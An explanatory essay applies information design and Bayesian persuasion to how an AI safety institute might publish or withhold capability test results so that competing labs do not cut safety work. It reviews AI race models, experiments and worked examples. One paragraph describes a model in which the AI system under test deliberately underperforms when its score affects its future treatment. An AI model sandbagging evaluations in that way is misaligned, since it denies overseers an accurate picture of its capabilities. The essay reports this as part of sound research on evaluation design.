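# Information Design for AI Capability Disclosure: What a Regulator Should Publish, Aggregate or Withhold

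## What a disclosure regime decides and why more information can do harm

Information design is a branch of economic theory that studies how a party can change what others do by controlling only what they learn. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys applications including grade disclosure, traffic routing and bank stress tests. Stress tests come closest to the problem that AI now poses, because a public authority examines private firms, learns which are weak, and has to decide how much to tell a market that will react.

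Government bodies that test advanced AI models hold similar results. Suppose a safety institute has just tested the newest models of two competing labs, A and B. Lab A's model is more capable, but neither lab knows the other's score. The institute fears that one or both will start *rushing*, that is, cutting safety work to gain speed in the race. It cannot order them to stay careful, but it can publish both scores, tell B privately how far behind it is, assure A that its lead is comfortable, or withhold everything until the models are on sale. The rules that govern these choices make up a *disclosure regime*, and an institute in this position is an *information designer*.

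Governments already make such choices. The British AI Security Institute tested over 30 models in about two years and shared the results mainly with government and AI companies before publishing a selection in aggregate, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. A Cato Institute commentary (2026) notes that the White House wants to keep some details of its own evaluations classified.

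### Four choices

Every regime has to settle which facts to release, to whom, in how much detail and when.

A single round of tests yields several facts that tell a competitor different things. A score on research tasks is evidence about the *capability gap*, the distance between the leading developer and its rival, while a finding that a model can break into computer networks is evidence about danger. The two are hard to separate. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) assumes that dangerous findings turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning that certifies only the hazard still gives the rival a hint about progress.

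A signal is *public* if all players see it and *private* if only one does. The choice of audience affects more than secrecy, because a lab that reads a public report also knows that its rival has read it. The level of detail can also differ by audience. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. As Ding recounts, the company published summaries of the model's benchmark results but routed the details of unpatched flaws through coordinated disclosure, the practice of alerting those who can fix a flaw before telling the public.

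The institute can disclose a model's exact score, a broad band, only that the model has passed some threshold, or an average across the industry. Giving less detail does not always conceal much. If there are only two labs and the institute publishes their average score, each lab can work out the other's score from its own. Timing also matters, because a score disclosed before a lab sets the budget for its next training run can change that budget, while the same score a month later may change nothing.

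### Games, beliefs and signals

Economists would describe the institute's problem as a *game*. A game has players, the actions open to each, and payoffs that depend on everybody's actions and on the *state*, a fact about the world that the players may be unsure of. Here, the players are Labs A and B, the actions are rushing and staying careful, and the state is the capability gap. An *equilibrium* is a set of plans, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own plan, given what it knows. Two labs can both rush in equilibrium even though each would prefer that both stay careful.

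What a player believes before any news arrives is its *prior*, and what it believes afterwards is its *posterior*. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other. In an invented example, lab B starts with a prior of 40% that the gap is small. The institute issues a notice whenever the two models land in the same broad performance band. That happens in 90% of cases when the gap is small, and in 30% of cases when it is large. If the notice appears, B's posterior for a small gap is

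(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.54, or about 67%.

If no notice appears, the same arithmetic gives 0.04 / 0.46, or about 9%, so B also learns from the absence of a notice, provided that B knows the rule. The notice appears 54% of the time, and the average of the two posteriors, weighted by how often each occurs, is exactly the original 40%. The average equals the prior under every rule, so a designer can make a player's belief rise in some cases and fall in others, but cannot change its average.

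The percentages 90 and 30 describe an *information structure*, a rule that sets, for each true state, the probabilities of the signals each player receives. The designer must choose one of infinitely many such structures, with publishing everything and publishing nothing as the two extremes.

### Commitment

The order of events is essential. In Bergemann and Morris's set-up, the designer first commits to a rule, then the state becomes fixed, then the players receive their signals and act. *Commitment* means that the designer can choose the rule before seeing the results and keep to it afterwards. The designer never needs to know the state, so long as the signal can depend on it. A doctor, for example, can order a diagnostic test without knowing whether the patient has the disease.

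That order separates information design from some related fields. Mechanism design, the wider field, also covers designers who change the payoffs or the rules of the game. A regulator does this when it fines a lab for skipping safety tests or makes a licence depend on them. An information designer leaves payoffs and permitted actions unchanged. Most regulators will have some powers of both kinds, but information may be all they have when testing is voluntary or the rival is in another country.

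In what economists call cheap talk, by contrast, the informed party chooses its message after seeing the facts, without being bound by any prior commitment. An institute that badly wants labs to be careful would be tempted to announce a comfortable gap every time, and the labs would soon ignore its announcements. *Bayesian persuasion*, the special case of information design with one receiver, depends on removing that temptation. The standard example is a prosecutor trying to persuade a judge. As *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) explains, the prosecutor's statements can carry information if he or she commits in advance both to a way of gathering evidence and to disclosing everything it yields.

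The designer also does not lie, since the players know the rule and the designer follows it. A lab that sees the notice in the example above knows that a third of such notices accompany a large gap, so the rule withholds information from the lab without giving it a false belief.

### How free information can hurt

Free information never harms a person deciding alone, since that person can ignore it. The statistician David Blackwell formalised this idea. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) summarises his result as showing that adding noise to an observation can never raise the expected payoff of a rational decision-maker who faces no other players. But other parties also have an interest in the decision. Suppose that lab B gains one point by rushing if the gap is small and loses one if it is large, while A's behaviour stays fixed. With the numbers used earlier, three regimes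 compare as follows.

| Regime | Chance that B rushes | B's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0% | 0 |
| Notice when both models share a band | 54% | 0.18 |
| Full disclosure | 40% | 0.40 |

B does better with each step towards openness, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but everyone who bears the risk of B's rushing would choose silence. Partial disclosure produces more rushing than full disclosure, because a signal that mixes in some large gaps still leaves B confident enough to rush. These payoffs are made up, and others would reverse the ranking. So would a different prior. If B's prior for a small gap were 60%, it would rush every time under silence, and only news of a large gap would stop it.

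In games, a player can lose by receiving information, because others react to the fact that the player has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* has an example with two firms that sell the same good at the same cost. If neither sees the other's output before setting its own, they earn equal profits. If one firm can see the other's output before choosing, the observed firm produces more because it knows its rival will respond by producing less, and the better-informed firm earns less than before. In the simplest textbook version, where the price is one minus total output and production costs nothing, its profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16. Ignoring the information would help only if the firm could convince its rival beforehand that it would do so. Zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are an exception, because in them more information cannot hurt the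 player who gets it, according to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (2020).

Being able to prove good news can also do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models a game between an attacker and a defender who may be strong or weak. If the attacker cannot tell which, he launches a minor attack. In a second version, an informed adviser sides with the defender and can offer proof. When the defender is strong, the adviser proves it and the attacker stays away. The attacker therefore takes silence as a sign of weakness and launches a major attack. On average, the defender is worse off than with no adviser. The adviser could prevent this by committing in advance to reveal nothing.

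In an older, classic case, Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, imagined people who hold claims to corn that pay out only in certain states of the world, such as good or bad weather. In a two-farmer version, again with invented numbers, one farmer harvests 100 sacks if the summer is wet and none if it is dry, the other harvests the reverse, and both summers are equally likely. Before anyone knows the weather, the farmers can insure each other by swapping half their claims, which guarantees each of them 50 sacks. If a perfect forecast arrives before they trade, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. The total harvest is the same, but one farmer gets 100 sacks and the other gets none. Hirshleifer argued that risk-averse people in this situation would pay a knowledgeable outsider to keep quiet until trading was over.

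The same article makes two qualifications that matter for designing a regime. First, if people have already traded away their risks, later news does them no such harm, so the damage comes from the timing of the news and not its content. Second, the argument is weaker if people can use the news productively. In Hirshleifer's model, each person can invest a little corn in either of two crops, each of which yields in only one of two possible states. Public news then steers everyone towards the crop that will yield, and this gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. A later paper, *The Two Faces of Information*, combines both effects in one model and finds conditions under which public information is undesirable even though it is free and precise.

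Who receives the information matters just as much. In Hirshleifer's numerical example, a person who alone learns the future state can raise their expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21 by rearranging purchases, and to 10.88 by speculating. If everybody learns it at once and there is nothing to invest in, expected utility stays at 9.54.

The analogy between an AI race and an insurance market is limited, because early news in a race does harm by removing the doubt that was holding a developer back. Bergemann and Morris give a general account that covers both cases. Extra information helps players fit their actions to the facts, but it also means that a player needs a sufficient reason for its action in every situation it can now tell apart. A lab that cannot distinguish a small gap from a large one stays careful if care is worthwhile on average, but once it can distinguish them, care must be worthwhile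 in both cases. The *obedience constraint* is the requirement that a player told to take an action does best by taking it, given what the recommendation reveals. Economists call the outcomes that satisfy all such constraints *Bayes correlated equilibria*. When players' private interests diverge from their joint interest, even a designer who wants only their good may have to withhold some information.

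### Capability results and technical know-how

Knowing how capable a system is differs from knowing how to build it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes openness about capabilities from openness about science, source code, data, safety techniques and goals, and finds that they have different consequences. Sharing code and algorithms narrows the gap between developers, and a leader with close rivals cannot easily pause for safety work. Openness about capabilities helps governments and the public prepare, and Bostrom notes that this does not require releasing technical detail. He rates the effect of such openness as mixed, since in some models it also intensifies the race between developers.

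Technical know-how can also be exchanged for concessions. In the model in *The IAEA Solution*, a leader shares technical discoveries with a laggard, who gives up one kind of technology in return. This exchange changes what the laggard can do. The theory of disclosure above concerns capability results, which change only what the laggard believes.

An institute that strips every technical detail from its reports may still redirect a competitor's research, because a credible report that a model has done something hard is evidence that it can be done. That is often what a research manager most wants to know. Ding gives a recent example in which OpenAI, by its own account, began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

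### A young application

As of early December 2026, no published paper appears to solve the regulator's full problem, which is to find, among all possible information structures, the one that best discourages competing developers from rushing. The closest papers address narrower problems. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) compares three fixed regimes, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. Ding analyses a lab that decides whether to issue a warning, and *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* analyses two labs that decide whether to show each other their evidence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) and *Racing to Ruin* (2026) include late or imperfect information, but take it as a given to which firms must adapt.

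*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) treats the publication of AI test results as a design problem. The designer sets the probability that the public sees the raw evaluation score; otherwise, the public sees nothing informative. The player in the model is the AI system under test, which can deliberately underperform. The more the score affects its future treatment, the stronger its incentive to underperform. If the score never enters the public record, the system performs at its full capability. This application does not include rival developers or their beliefs about each other.

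## Find out which beliefs make a developer rush

A disclosure regime works only by changing beliefs, so a regulator needs to know which belief makes a developer rush before deciding what to publish. A lab may cut safety work because it thinks a rival is close, because it thinks it has fallen behind, or because it can't tell where it stands. Publishing the scores of two evenly matched labs may be the worst thing an institute could do if closeness is the cause, but it may be the best if the cause is uncertainty. In the formal models, the causes are mostly closeness and uncertainty, while the limited experimental evidence tends to point to falling behind.

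### A race that the better performer always wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability x, equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. The team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety reduces the team's performance, which is x − s, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

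A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after any disaster, and 1 − η if a rival's AI works, where η (eta) stands for enmity. At η = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at η = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Abandoning safety altogether gains a team one point of performance, and μ determines how much that gain matters relative to capability. The gain equals the average difference in capability between two teams if μ is 3, and is three times that difference if μ is 1.

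The model has three information regimes, described here for two teams. Under *no information*, teams do not know even their own capability, so both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth ηs more than losing, so the expected gain is εηs/μ. The expected loss is ε/2, because the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens half the time. Gain and loss balance at s = μ/(2η). If μ/(2η) exceeds 1, both teams choose complete safety.

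Under *private information*, each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. The equilibrium is s = x/(1 + η), again with a ceiling of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they will probably lose otherwise. A disaster requires a weak winner, and since the more capable team still always wins, that can happen only if both teams are weak.

Under *public information*, both teams know the capability gap, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake only by dropping its own safety just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff is then just below s − Δ, compared with (1 − η)s if it lets the leader win, so overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no greater than Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/η, or complete safety if the gap exceeds η, and wins. If the teams know they are level, both abandon safety entirely.

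The overall chance of disaster is the winner's risk averaged over all possible capabilities. Without information, it is 1 − μ/(2η), or zero if that is negative. When μ is at least 1 + η, it is (1 + η)²/(3μ²) under private information and η/μ − η²/(3μ²) under public information. When μ is smaller, the chance under private information is 1 − 2μ/(3 + 3η), while the formula for public information still applies as long as μ is at least η. The results for η = 0.9 are as follows.

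| Importance of capability (μ) | No information | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| 1.44 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but the ranking of private and public information changes. Armstrong and colleagues explain that the risk under private information comes from races in which both teams are weak, and the chance of such a race falls as 1/μ². Under public information, the risk comes from races in which the teams are close, and that chance falls only as 1/μ. Private information is therefore safer than public information when capability matters a great deal.

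The effect of a public announcement also depends on its content, which these averages obscure. At η = 0.9, the disaster risk is 0.89 after an announced gap of 0.1 and zero after an announced gap of 0.9 or more. If an institute published only wide gaps, developers could infer that the gap was narrow whenever it published nothing.

### Adding luck

Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose players are two states racing for a military technology, dropped the assumption that the slightest edge guarantees victory. In their model, state i has performance kᵢ = xᵢ − sᵢ and beats state j with probability

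e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ)).

The parameter m, *decisiveness*, measures how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52.5% chance of winning at m = 1, about 65% at m = 6 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer wins for certain and the strategies become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Proposition 4 shows that risk rises with decisiveness (m) under no information and private information, wherever risk is above zero. For public information, the proof covers only a weaker claim, that risk is higher when m is unlimited than when it is close to zero. Proposition 5 shows that states that do not know their own capability are never at greater risk than states that privately know it, but whether private or public information is riskier depends on m. With μ = 1.44 and η = 0.9, private information is riskier below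 about m = 6, and public information is riskier above it.

When two states know they are equally capable, how much safety they choose depends on how much luck affects the race. Each balances the gain from cutting safety against its cost by choosing s = 2/(mη), up to the ceiling of 1. With η = 0.9, both stay completely safe until m reaches about 2.2. They choose a safety level of 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.11 at m = 20. A close race is therefore dangerous only to the extent that cutting corners reliably wins it. Under private information, much of the risk comes from weak states facing rivals of unknown strength, and these weak states restore safety more slowly as m falls.

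The threshold of 6 deserves less weight than its precision suggests, because it applies to one pair of parameter values. At those values, the extra risk from public information appears at around m = 6 but nearly disappears as m grows without limit, where the table above shows equal risk under private and public information.

One printed formula also needs correcting. For unlimited m, Emery-Xu and colleagues give the condition for public information to be riskier than private as μ > ((η + 1)³ + η²)/(3η). Comparing the two risk formulas above produces a square where they have a cube:

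μ > ((η + 1)² + η²)/(3η).

At η = 0.9, the printed condition puts the switch, the point where public information becomes riskier than private, at μ = 2.84. But at μ = 2 the risk is already 0.38 under public information and 0.30 under private. The corrected condition holds only where μ is at least 1 + η, or 1.9 in this case, so it doesn't cover the actual switch at about μ = 1.44.

No regulator can measure decisiveness, m, directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest inferring it from how sure participants are about the path ahead, and they illustrate this with the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast how long the work would take. Spending on speed then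 rose much faster than spending on safety. By the same reasoning, decisiveness is probably high for a technology that improves on an existing one and low for one that needs a new idea. Parts of AI research fit each description. An institute that has tested several generations of models could at least check how often the leading lab kept its lead.

### What a wide gap does to each side

In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a laggard that learns it is far behind still cuts corners rather than giving up. They write that public knowledge lowers risk by keeping weak laggards from cutting corners, but their equilibrium strategies do not support this. In the limit of unlimited m, the laggard's safety is 1 − η times the leader's, so at η = 0.9 it never rises above 0.1, however wide the gap. Solving the model at m = 6 and η = 0.9, which includes luck, gives a similar pattern.

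| Capability gap | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Laggard's chance of winning | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Risk falls as the gap widens because the leader becomes careful and usually wins. The laggard becomes slightly more reckless because its precautions benefit it only if it wins, and it has little chance of winning unless it skimps on them. In the model, the laggard also has no reason to leave the race, because it loses nothing by taking part.

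The loser's AI system may also cause a disaster, and one extension of the model counts the loser's safety towards the overall risk. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. In the no-information regime with η = 0.9, giving winner and loser equal weight cuts safety to 55% of its former level, unless safety was already at its ceiling. In simulations of the public regime, danger also rises as the loser's weight grows.

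A regulator that plans to announce a wide gap should therefore ask which developer the news will calm. Reassuring the leader is useful, but much less so than persuading the laggard to slow down. The model predicts that the laggard will slow down only if we add something to it, such as a cost of staying in the race that outweighs a small chance of winning.

### Four historical races

The paper sorts four episodes by whether capabilities were public and whether the gap was wide. Its example of a wide but hidden gap is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", hoping the United States would accept that it was behind. The US Air Force believed him, and privately credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States responded with a rapid build-up. By 1961 it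 had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly revealed how few missiles it had.

Their example of a narrow gap made public is Sputnik, the first satellite. Its launch in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American programme he had been content to let run late, and the first American satellite followed four months later. They cite the nuclear non-proliferation treaty as an example of a wide gap made public, since states such as Argentina and Brazil forgo a weapons race under it that they would be unlikely to win. Their example of a narrow gap kept secret is South Africa, which built six nuclear weapons without provoking its neighbours into a race.

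The cases fit the model less neatly than this arrangement implies. American planners in 1957 lacked information, but they also confidently and falsely believed that they were behind, so the missile race supports the view that falling behind causes rushing at least as well as the view that uncertainty does. Sputnik was evidence to the United States both that its rival was close and that its rival was ahead. Missile counts also do not measure corner-cutting on safety. The South African case is the weakest, since it is hard to name a state that South Africa was racing.

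### Evidence that falling behind drives rushing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied the question by recruiting 471 people online and pairing them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose simultaneously between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Each race lasted at least five rounds, and every round after that had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

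The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including earlier earnings. The chance of a setback grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The players could see each other's progress and previous moves throughout.

The researchers' preregistered hypotheses failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were about as careful as those facing 60%, with a difference of only 0.03 standard deviations. Players' general appetite for risk, measured before the race, did not predict their choices either. However, the group with a 10% maximum, added later, chose Unsafe more often than either of the other groups, by about a third of a standard deviation.

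The experiment's evidence on competition comes from exploratory regressions on 2,888 decisions by 338 players. The strongest predictor in the main analysis was the rival's last move. In a version without interaction terms, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times higher if the rival had just done so. This effect was weaker and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057) in a separate regression that gave each pair its own baseline, so some of the apparent copying may reflect pairs that were aggressive from the start.

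The finding in the title is less secure. In the model without interaction terms, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The expected pattern appears only when the model lets the effect of position vary with the previous moves. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% (p = 0.048), but this result is not significant if the regression omits the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe, the estimate instead links a lead to more Unsafe play.

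The effect of a player's position is hard to isolate, partly because unsafe choices move a player forward, so the players in front include many who would take risks in any position. Fernández Domingos and Han describe their estimates as associations, not causal effects. An experiment that gave randomly chosen players a head start would separate the effect of position from the habits that led to it.

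Even a firm result of this kind would not contradict the formal models, because in the table for m = 6 the laggard takes more risk than the leader at every gap above zero. The experiment would differ from the models on the total amount of rushing, which the models predict is greatest when the two sides are level. Every player in the experiment saw the true state of the race, so it cannot show whether hiding that state would have made anyone more careful. Its setbacks harmed only the winner, whereas the disasters in the models harm everyone. Its players also learned of a rival's move immediately, while a real lab may find out months later.

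The effect of the rival's last move may still be the most useful clue for a regulator. If labs respond mainly to how carefully a rival behaves, evidence about the rival's safety work could matter more to them than evidence about its capability.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with language models as players. They first refitted the human regression to the public data and matched the main coefficients to within 0.002, which makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new evidence about people. The models differed widely. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

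In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it was in front, which fits the idea that falling behind causes rushing. When the prompt described the company's executive as keen on risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe in 50% of decisions when it was last and 63% when it was in front. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time whatever its position, unless the prompt gave its executive a personality.

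Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model could follow the game. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, recalled the rules correctly in 97% of tests but worked out the current state of the race in only 37%. The replication is better evidence about the influence of prompts than about the beliefs of AI developers.

### More rivals and shared findings

Besides having beliefs about the gap between labs, a developer knows roughly how many rivals it has. By the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with μ = 3 and η = 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 0.33 without information, from 0.13 to 0.46 under private information and from 0.27 to 0.51 under public information. When capability matters even more, however, extra teams lower the risk under private information, because the winner of a crowded race is less likely to be weak.

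*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and disaster becomes more likely. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of success has become negative. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explains that the other firms are racing and a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

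In a market like that, each firm keeps racing because it believes the others will not stop, so a report on the capability gap may be irrelevant. The same account suggests that a firm might change that belief by convincingly committing to move more slowly and invest more in safety, and its competitors should then slow down as well. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up development, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that the effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make the race safer.

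*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the warnings about closeness. In its model, labs choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research. Faster research brings rewards sooner and improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but it adds to a risk of catastrophe that all labs share. Three racing labs take 18 months to pass through the most dangerous period of development, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set the best pace for the three jointly, they would take 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe.

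Gan supposes that every lab publishes its capability findings at once. The labs then slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. No lab can pull ahead, so speed no longer helps it win the prize. Each lab's research also moves a frontier that all of them share, so extra effort changes the arrival date and the shared risk in the same proportion, and the lab faces the same trade-off between them as under the common rule. Both effects are needed to slow the labs to that pace. If speed stopped affecting the prize but the labs kept separate frontiers, they would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

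Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a hypothetical scenario worked out by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. The argument holds only if labs publish all their research immediately, because a delay gives the publishing lab a head start and keeping research private restores the reason to hurry. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who would read the same findings.

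These conditions explain why Gan's conclusion differs so much from Bostrom's warning about sharing code and algorithms. Partial sharing brings labs closer together but leaves a lead to be won, which is the most dangerous position in the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu. Complete pooling removes that lead. Publishing test scores can show two labs that they are level, but it does not prevent either from pulling ahead. Gan's result therefore supports sharing research, if the conditions can be met, but not disclosing capability results.

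### The question that comes first

In a summary of their paper, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager advise readers not to rely too much on any single model, including their own, and to test a model's assumptions against real races. A safety institute may be better placed than most to do this. It could record when each lab learned of a rival's results and then check whether the lab shortened its testing before release or moved staff out of safety work. It would need to analyze leaders and laggards separately, because the same news can calm one and alarm the other. It would also need to distinguish labs that learned of a rival's capability from labs that learned of its conduct.

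A regulator should first use such a record to find out whether developers rush because the gap between them is narrow, because they are far behind, or because they don't know how wide the gap is. If they rush because the gap is narrow, the regulator should hesitate to reveal that two labs are level. If they rush because they are far behind, an accurate report of the gap may reassure the leader without slowing the laggards, who are the greater source of danger. If they rush because they are uncertain, withholding the results prolongs the problem.

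## Design a signal for one developer

Suppose a regulator knows that a leading lab cuts safety work when it believes its rival is close behind. The regulator still has to decide how much to tell the lab about its rival. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) solves this kind of problem for one sender and one receiver, using a single graph to find the best signal.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction and a judge wants the right verdict. Both initially believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. Without evidence the judge always acquits, and if the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that points to guilt in every guilty case and in three out of every seven innocent ones. Half the defendants it points to are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she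 convicts 60% of the time. She does so even though she knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions.

### A string stretched over a graph

After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge's belief is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four. These posteriors average to the original 30%, as Bayes' rule requires. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that some signal can produce any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, so the sender can choose the posteriors first and work out the signal afterwards. If the prior is p, and the sender wants a posterior of q to occur with overall probability t, they must send the matching message with probability qt/p when the fact is true and (1 − q)t/(1 − p) when it is false. For the prosecutor's 50% posterior, these probabilities are 1 and 3/7.

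The best posteriors can be found on a graph of the prosecutor's payoff against the judge's belief in guilt. The payoff is 0 when the belief is below one-half and 1 otherwise. A straight line joining two points on the graph represents a signal that moves the judge's belief to one of those two points. The line's height at the prior is the prosecutor's average payoff from that signal, so the best signal is the one whose line is highest there.

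A string stretched tightly over the top of the graph therefore traces the best average payoff at every prior. Here it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the prior goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At a prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. Economists call the string the *concave envelope*. A curve is concave if a straight line between two of its points never passes above it, and the envelope is the lowest concave curve that never dips below the payoff graph. The technique is older than Bayesian persuasion, and *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) traces it to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games.

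### One lab and a doubtful lead

The method also applies to a lab. In this invented example, Lab A is ahead of its rival but does not know by how much. As with Lab B in the earlier example, rushing gains A 1 if the gap is narrow, because it protects the lead, and loses A 1 if the gap is wide, because A would have won anyway and has only added risk. Staying careful earns 0, and A stays careful when it is indifferent. For now, the rival's behaviour is fixed and the institute can commit to whatever rule it announces.

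If A believes the gap is narrow with probability p, rushing earns A p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so A rushes whenever p is above one-half. A starts at p = 0.6. The institute wants as little rushing as possible.

The graph of rushing looks like the prosecutor's: it is zero up to one-half and 1 beyond that. But since the institute wants a low value, it stretches the string underneath the graph. The string lies along zero up to one-half, then rises in a straight line, reaching 1 where A is certain that the gap is narrow. At 0.6 the string's height is 0.2, so the least possible rushing is 20%.

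The institute should aim for the posteriors at the ends of that sloping line, 0.5 and 1. They average to 0.6 if A ends up at 0.5 in 80% of cases and at 1 in the other 20%. The institute achieves this by sending a reassuring message whenever the gap is wide and in two-thirds of the cases where it is narrow. Out of 100 cases, A receives the message in 40 where the gap is wide and 40 where it is narrow, so its posterior is exactly 0.5 and it stays careful. In the remaining 20 cases, A learns that the gap is narrow and rushes.

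| Regime, starting from p = 0.6 | Chance that A rushes | A's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100% | 0.20 |
| Full publication | 60% | 0.60 |
| Best signal | 20% | 0.20 |

The obedience constraint gives the same answer without a graph. Bergemann and Morris use it to solve the similar case of a government that wants a firm to invest. Suppose the institute always reassures A when the gap is wide, and let c be the share of narrow gaps in which it also reassures A. A obeys only if its possible gain from ignoring the message, 0.6c, is no larger than its possible loss, 0.4, so c cannot exceed two-thirds.

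Kamenica and Gentzkow show that two features of this signal hold much more generally. First, A rushes only when it is certain that rushing is right. If the institute sometimes sent the alarming message when the gap was wide, it could send the reassuring message in those cases instead. That would prevent A from rushing in them and let the reassuring message cover more narrow gaps too. Second, when A does what the institute wants, it is only just persuaded. If A were more strongly reassured, the institute could have covered more narrow gaps with the same message.

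Information does little to change the behavior of a lab that is nearly sure of its position. When the prior p is above one-half, the best signal reduces the probability that A rushes to 2p − 1. At a prior of 0.9, A still rushes 80% of the time, compared with 90% under full publication. Changing the payoffs can then achieve more. If a fine raised A's loss from rushing at a wide gap from 1 to 2, A would rush only if its belief were above two-thirds, so at a prior of 0.6 publishing nothing would be enough to stop it.

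Silence also prevents all rushing if A's initial belief is 0.4, as Lab B's was, whereas full publication would again cause rushing 40% of the time. The institute could still disclose some cases without causing any rushing. If it identified a third of the wide gaps, or 20 cases in 100, A's belief in the other 80 cases would rise only to one-half. An institute that owes the public some account of its work could therefore publish those 20.

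The right policy therefore depends on what A already believes, and the institute has to find that out before it publishes anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow offer a quick test, which is whether the institute, if it knew the truth, would ever want to share it with A. At a prior belief of 0.6, it would whenever the gap is wide. At 0.4 it would not, because A is already careful. Disclosure cannot help if the institute would never want to share the truth. If it sometimes would, and a slight change of belief would not alter what A does, some signal is sure to help.

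### Where disclosure helps and where it harms

A real lab can also rush a little or a lot. Let r(p) be the amount of rushing at belief p. With a signal, expected rushing is the average of r over the posteriors the signal produces. If r is concave, that average is at most r(p), so disclosure never increases rushing, and full publication is best. If r is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, disclosure never reduces rushing, and silence is best.

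Suppose r is the square root of p, so the lab starts cutting corners at the first suspicion of a close rival. At a prior of 0.6, expected rushing is 0.77 under silence and 0.60 under full publication. If r is instead the square of p, the lab cuts many corners only when it is nearly sure it has a close rival. Expected rushing is still 0.60 under full publication but falls to 0.36 under silence.

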